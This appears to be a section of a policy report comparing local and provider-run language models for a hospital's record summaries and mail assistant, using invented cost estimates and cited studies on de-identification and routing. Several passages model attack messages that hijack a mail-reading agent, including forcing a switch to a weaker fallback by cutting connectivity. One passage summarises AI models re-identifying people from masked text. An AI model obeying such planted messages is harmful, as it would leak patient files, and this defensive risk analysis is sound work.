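A hospital wants one tool to summarise patient records and another to handle mail from outside. For the summaries, a local model would run on a network with no internet connection and read only what hospital staff have written. The mail assistant would read messages from anyone, open patient files and send replies, so even a local version would need a connection. All the numbers in this example are invented, and those for missed errors and hijackings come from the earlier examples.

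The hospital makes these assumptions:

- **Mistakes:** Readers miss serious errors in 100 of the local model's 10,000 summaries a year and in 40 of the provider-run model's, at an average cost of €1,000 each. In the mail, the local model makes 100 unnoticed mistakes and the provider-run model 40, at €200 each.
- **Hijacking:** Ten attack messages a year each have a 20% chance of success against the local model and 1% against the provider-run one, at €500,000 per success.
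- **Mass leak of records:** A leak costs €20 million. Its yearly chance is 0.1% for the isolated server, 0.3% for a connected local server and 0.5% for the provider.
- **Loss of service:** The local server fails twice a year, at €5,000 each time. The provider cuts the hospital off once in ten years, which costs €50,000.

The table gives the expected yearly losses in thousands of euros.

| Kind of loss | Summaries, local | Summaries, provider-run | Mail, local | Mail, provider-run |
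|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Hijacking | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Mass leak | 20 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Loss of service | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 145 | 1,090 | 163 |

For summaries, the local model is slightly better, because its lower risk of a leak outweighs its 60 extra errors. But the provider-run model is better if a missed error costs more than €1,250 on average, or if the provider's yearly chance of a leak is below one in 235 instead of one in 200. No hospital can estimate that chance so precisely. The hospital should start by studying the cost of errors, which is easier because it can follow up a sample of them.

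For mail, the provider-run model is much safer. The local model would become the better choice only if the provider leaked the records more often than about once every 20 years, or if the local model's chance of obeying an attack message fell from 20% to below about 1.5%.

The result depends mainly on the cost of a hijacking, which depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If a secretary has to check and send every reply, and a hijacking therefore costs only €5,000, the local total falls to €100,000 and the provider-run total to €113,500, too small a difference to favor either option. Checking 10,000 replies a year at a minute each would take the secretary 167 hours.

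### When an average hides a disaster

The table counts the provider's possible leak as a loss of €100,000 a year, but this is an average of many years with no loss and a rare year with a €20 million loss. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with the provider and 1% with the isolated server. If a €20 million loss would close the hospital, saving a few thousand euros elsewhere in the table can't make up for the provider's higher chance of a leak.

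The hospital should therefore set a limit before it compares averages. It might reject any option with more than a 2% chance, over ten years, of a loss it could not survive. With these numbers, that limit rules out the provider for summaries and both mail assistants, since even the connected local server has about a 3% chance of a leak. The hospital would have to redesign the assistant, for example by letting it open only the files of patients with an appointment that month, so that no single leak could expose every patient.

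An average cost per error can also hide rare but severe harm. An average of €1,000 per missed error could mean that 99 errors do no harm and one costs €100,000 because it badly injures a patient. Errors may also cluster, because a model that misreads an abbreviation will probably misread it in every record where it appears. The hospital should count deaths and serious injuries separately instead of relying on a total in euros.

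A health ministry has to consider how many hospitals could have their records leaked at the same time. If 300 hospitals each run an isolated server, the ministry can expect a leak at one of them about every three years. If all 300 use the same provider, and one failure there exposes them all, there is a one in 200 chance each year that every hospital's records will leak at once. A ministry can help one hospital through a leak much more easily than it can help 300 at the same time.

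### A public chatbot, clinical advice and cyber defence

The same questions help even where an institution has no numbers. A public benefits chatbot should have no access to claimants' files, so a leak would expose only what people typed into it. If the service fails, claimants can telephone instead. Local control therefore protects little, and the choice depends mostly on how often the chatbot misleads ordinary claimants in the languages they use. Lu and colleagues cite New York City's legal chatbot, which cost over $600,000 to build. The city shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. A ministry should choose whichever model makes fewer such mistakes in its own tests, though a hosted model has the added advantage of its provider's filters against abuse.

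With clinical advice, a single error can kill a patient, and a doctor who asks because the case is unfamiliar is less likely to notice a wrong answer. This favours the more accurate model, provided it doesn't guess more often. A doctor can often ask about a drug interaction without mentioning a patient, which reduces the confidentiality risk. If the question requires the whole record, the hospital has to weigh the difference in the two models' errors on its own past cases against the risk of exposing the record.

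Like the French tax authority, a ministry working on cyber defence needs both a strong model and secrecy, so which model it should use depends on what the text it submits would reveal. It can send code that is already public to a frontier model and use a local one for logs from a break-in.

### Sending only some text to the provider

That division is a simple form of routing, in which an institution uses different models for different text. The safest rule is to choose the model by where the text comes from. For example, everything from the patient record system goes to the local model, whatever it contains. This rule also sends the weaker model some requests that contain nothing sensitive, so researchers have built software that assesses each request separately.

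*PRISM* (2025) describes a system that rates how sensitive the names and other details in a prompt are. It then chooses the local model, the provider's model or both. If it chooses both, it randomly alters the sensitive details before sending the prompt to the provider's model, which writes a rough answer. The small local model then completes that answer using the original prompt.

Software that decides which requests are sensitive can be wrong. If 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 requests are sensitive and the software misjudges 1% of those, it wrongly sends 20 to the provider. The choice of model can also reveal information. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) cites research in which an observer could tell from encrypted traffic alone which model had served a request. That hardly matters to a hospital, but a foreign ministry may reveal that something confidential is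 happening if its staff suddenly stop using the provider's model.

Two models can also write an answer together, word by word. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports one medical test in which a large remote model without the private information was right 38.7% of the time, a small local model with it was right 50.1% of the time, and the two together were right 66.4% of the time. But even when the local machine combined the two models' predictions, the remote provider received each chosen word, so it could read any diagnosis in the answer.

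### Removing personal data first

An institution can remove the personal details from a text and send the rest, as Ukraine does for its Diia assistant. How well this works depends on the software that finds the details. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on 100 notes about children with cancer at a Texas hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the 5,322 identifiers, such as names, dates and telephone numbers. TiDE, a tool built for the purpose, found 76%, though it ran without the list of patients' details it normally uses.

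At 96%, about two identifiers remain in each note. Many of the missed identifiers were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or a building's name, and the human annotators had missed some of these too. Sonnet's score on the ten notes with the most disagreement fell from 97% to 85% after an expert corrected the annotations. Adding the hospital's own kinds of identifiers to the instructions raised it to 98%, while elaborate systems with several models did no better overall. A hospital could therefore gain a lot from having a clerk list its abbreviations and buildings.

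Sonnet is a provider-run model, however, so a hospital that doesn't want the provider to see its notes needs a local tool for this step. *Morpheus* (2026) cites a test on 250 German letters in which a compressed Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters removed 99.2% of the characters that identified patients. That test covered only names, birth dates, patient numbers and addresses. In *Morpheus*'s own test of a Greek tool, 254 of the 271 identifiers the tool missed were dates of care or references to institutions, which the German test did not count.

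Results from one hospital may not hold at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) mentions a trained model that found 39% of the names in another collection of nursing notes, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), the scores of three tools fell by 5% to 25% as documents got longer, so a hospital should include its longest records when it tests a tool.

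Even perfect removal of names may not hide who a text is about. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people and had AI models with web search try to identify the people. They then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews where models had succeeded, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. These people had public web pages, which most patients don't, so the figure is probably much too high for a hospital. Still, Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital data, without names or addresses, in which news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

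Removing details also makes answers worse. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced each detail with a numbered label, so London might become "location 1". The table shows percentage scores for GPT-4o mini, which its provider runs, and Gemma 2 27B, which a hospital could run itself.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, original text | GPT-4o mini, labels | Gemma 2 27B, original text |
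|---|---|---|---|
| Broad academic exam | 63 | 55 | 55 |
| Medical exam | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Questions about supplied documents | 80 | 32 | 63 |

With labels in place of the removed details, GPT-4o mini lost its whole lead over Gemma on the academic exam. On questions about supplied documents, which most resemble work with patient records, it went from well ahead to far behind. These models are old, and a better labelling tool would do less damage than this one, which hid the words "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. Still, a hospital that plans to send records with details removed to a frontier model should compare the results with those of a local model that reads the full records. If it does remove details, it should use distinct labels. Replacing every detail with the same "redacted" mark lowered GPT-4o mini's score on a reasoning test from 73% to 52%, while labels lowered it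 only to 70%.

### A frontier model in the customer's building

An institution may be able to avoid this loss of detail by running a closed model on its own premises. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Google's Gemini was the first closed frontier model available this way, in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. One is fully disconnected and runs on hardware Google supplies. The other runs on the customer's hardware, while Google manages the software over a connection. Both offer models from the Gemini Flash line. IT Brief UK reports that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the disconnected version.

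Anthropic and OpenAI have now followed. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), from 2 December, says Claude is available inside customers' own data centres on equipment called AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way, though the choice of models will vary by country. Prompts and answers stay on the premises, but the equipment remains linked to Amazon's cloud for management. The customer must provide the building, power and cooling, and installation then usually takes three to six months.

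This arrangement reduces disclosure to the provider much more than it reduces dependence on the provider. A government could still order Amazon to stop managing the equipment or Anthropic to stop supplying models. A foreign hospital might even have more trouble getting a licence, because a copy of the weights would have to enter its country. Google's disconnected version should keep running after such an order, but the hospital would still need Google for the next model. Buyers should also ask which of the provider's filters come with the equipment, and who watches for attacks once the provider can't see the traffic.

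In the invented example, a frontier model on an isolated network would miss 40 errors, as the provider's model does, but would have the local server's lower risks of a leak and a cut-off. Its expected loss for summaries would be €70,000 a year, compared with €130,000 for the weaker local model. It would therefore be worth the hospital paying up to €60,000 a year more for it, but that is unlikely to cover a share of a data centre unless many hospitals use it together. Amazon offers the equipment to approved groups of organisations.

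OpenAI is testing an option that customers don't have to build themselves. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of customers began a pilot in November. The pilot uses confidential computing, and outsiders can check the hardware's security. If this works as described, it would lower the risk of a leak for hospitals that could never afford their own equipment, but it would not lower their risk of losing access to the model.

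### A local model in reserve

A local fallback addresses the remaining risk, which is losing access to the provider's model. The hospital uses that model every day and keeps a weaker one ready on its own server. Confidential text still goes to the provider in normal times, so the fallback doesn't protect it then. In the invented example, loss of the provider's service costs an average of only €5,000 a year, so a fallback for summaries would hardly pay for itself. A fallback is worth far more to an international court under American sanctions, or to a ministry that can't pay benefits without its system.

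A fallback that nobody has used may fail when the hospital needs it. Instructions written for one model can work badly with another, and staff need to know that the answers will be worse. The hospital could switch to the local model for one day a month and have readers check more of the summaries that day.

A weaker fallback model should also start with fewer permissions than the model it replaces. The hospital's mail assistant, for example, could draft replies for a secretary to send. If it kept its permission to send files after switching to the weak model, each attack message would be 20 times as likely to succeed. An attacker might even disrupt the hospital's internet connection to trigger the switch.

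### Buy, build or combine

Lu and colleagues place most of these arrangements in a wider framework for governments. A government can buy access to a model by paying for each request or leasing a private copy. It can build its own by training a model from scratch or adapting an open one. Or it can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a purchased model, connecting one to a private collection of documents, or sharing a system with a company under national control. Singapore's skills agency, for example, analyses 30,000 cases a quarter with a purchased model while the data stay in a controlled environment.

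The list omits running someone else's open-weight model unchanged, which is neither buying nor building in this sense. This is probably the most common choice for a hospital that wants a local model.

The framework offers seven perspectives for choosing between the routes: sovereignty; privacy, safety and security; cost; economic development; national resources; fit with local language and law; and how prices and abilities change over time. It gives them no fixed weights, which is reasonable for a guide meant for very different countries. Several of the researchers helped develop the Singaporean and Swiss national models, so they know well what building one involves.

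Despite its name, the perspective on privacy, safety and security is mostly about data: where they are stored, how attackers might reconstruct them, who can see the logs and whether the public trusts the arrangement. Its passage on cyber-security discusses models that write malware or help defenders, but not agents that follow instructions in a stranger's email. Elsewhere, Lu and colleagues warn that agents bring significant security risks, recommend human approval, and list red-teaming and protection against hidden instructions among the demands of building. But a government that buys a model needs to know these things just as much, and the framework does not directly compare how many wrong, harmful or hijacked results each option would produce.

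For the hospital's mail assistant, a local model would do better on sovereignty, on where the data are stored and on control of the logs. A committee that scored only the seven perspectives could easily choose it and miss an expected hijacking loss of €1 million a year. Estimating losses for each use first would reveal this loss, and the government could then apply the other perspectives to the remaining options.

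Lu and colleagues sensibly advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as a wider gap in ability, a change in a provider's prices or a new law. An institution should add a failed safety test, a new kind of attack and a new permission for an agent, which their examples don't include. In the invented example, letting the mail assistant send its own replies turned a near tie into a difference of €927,000 a year.
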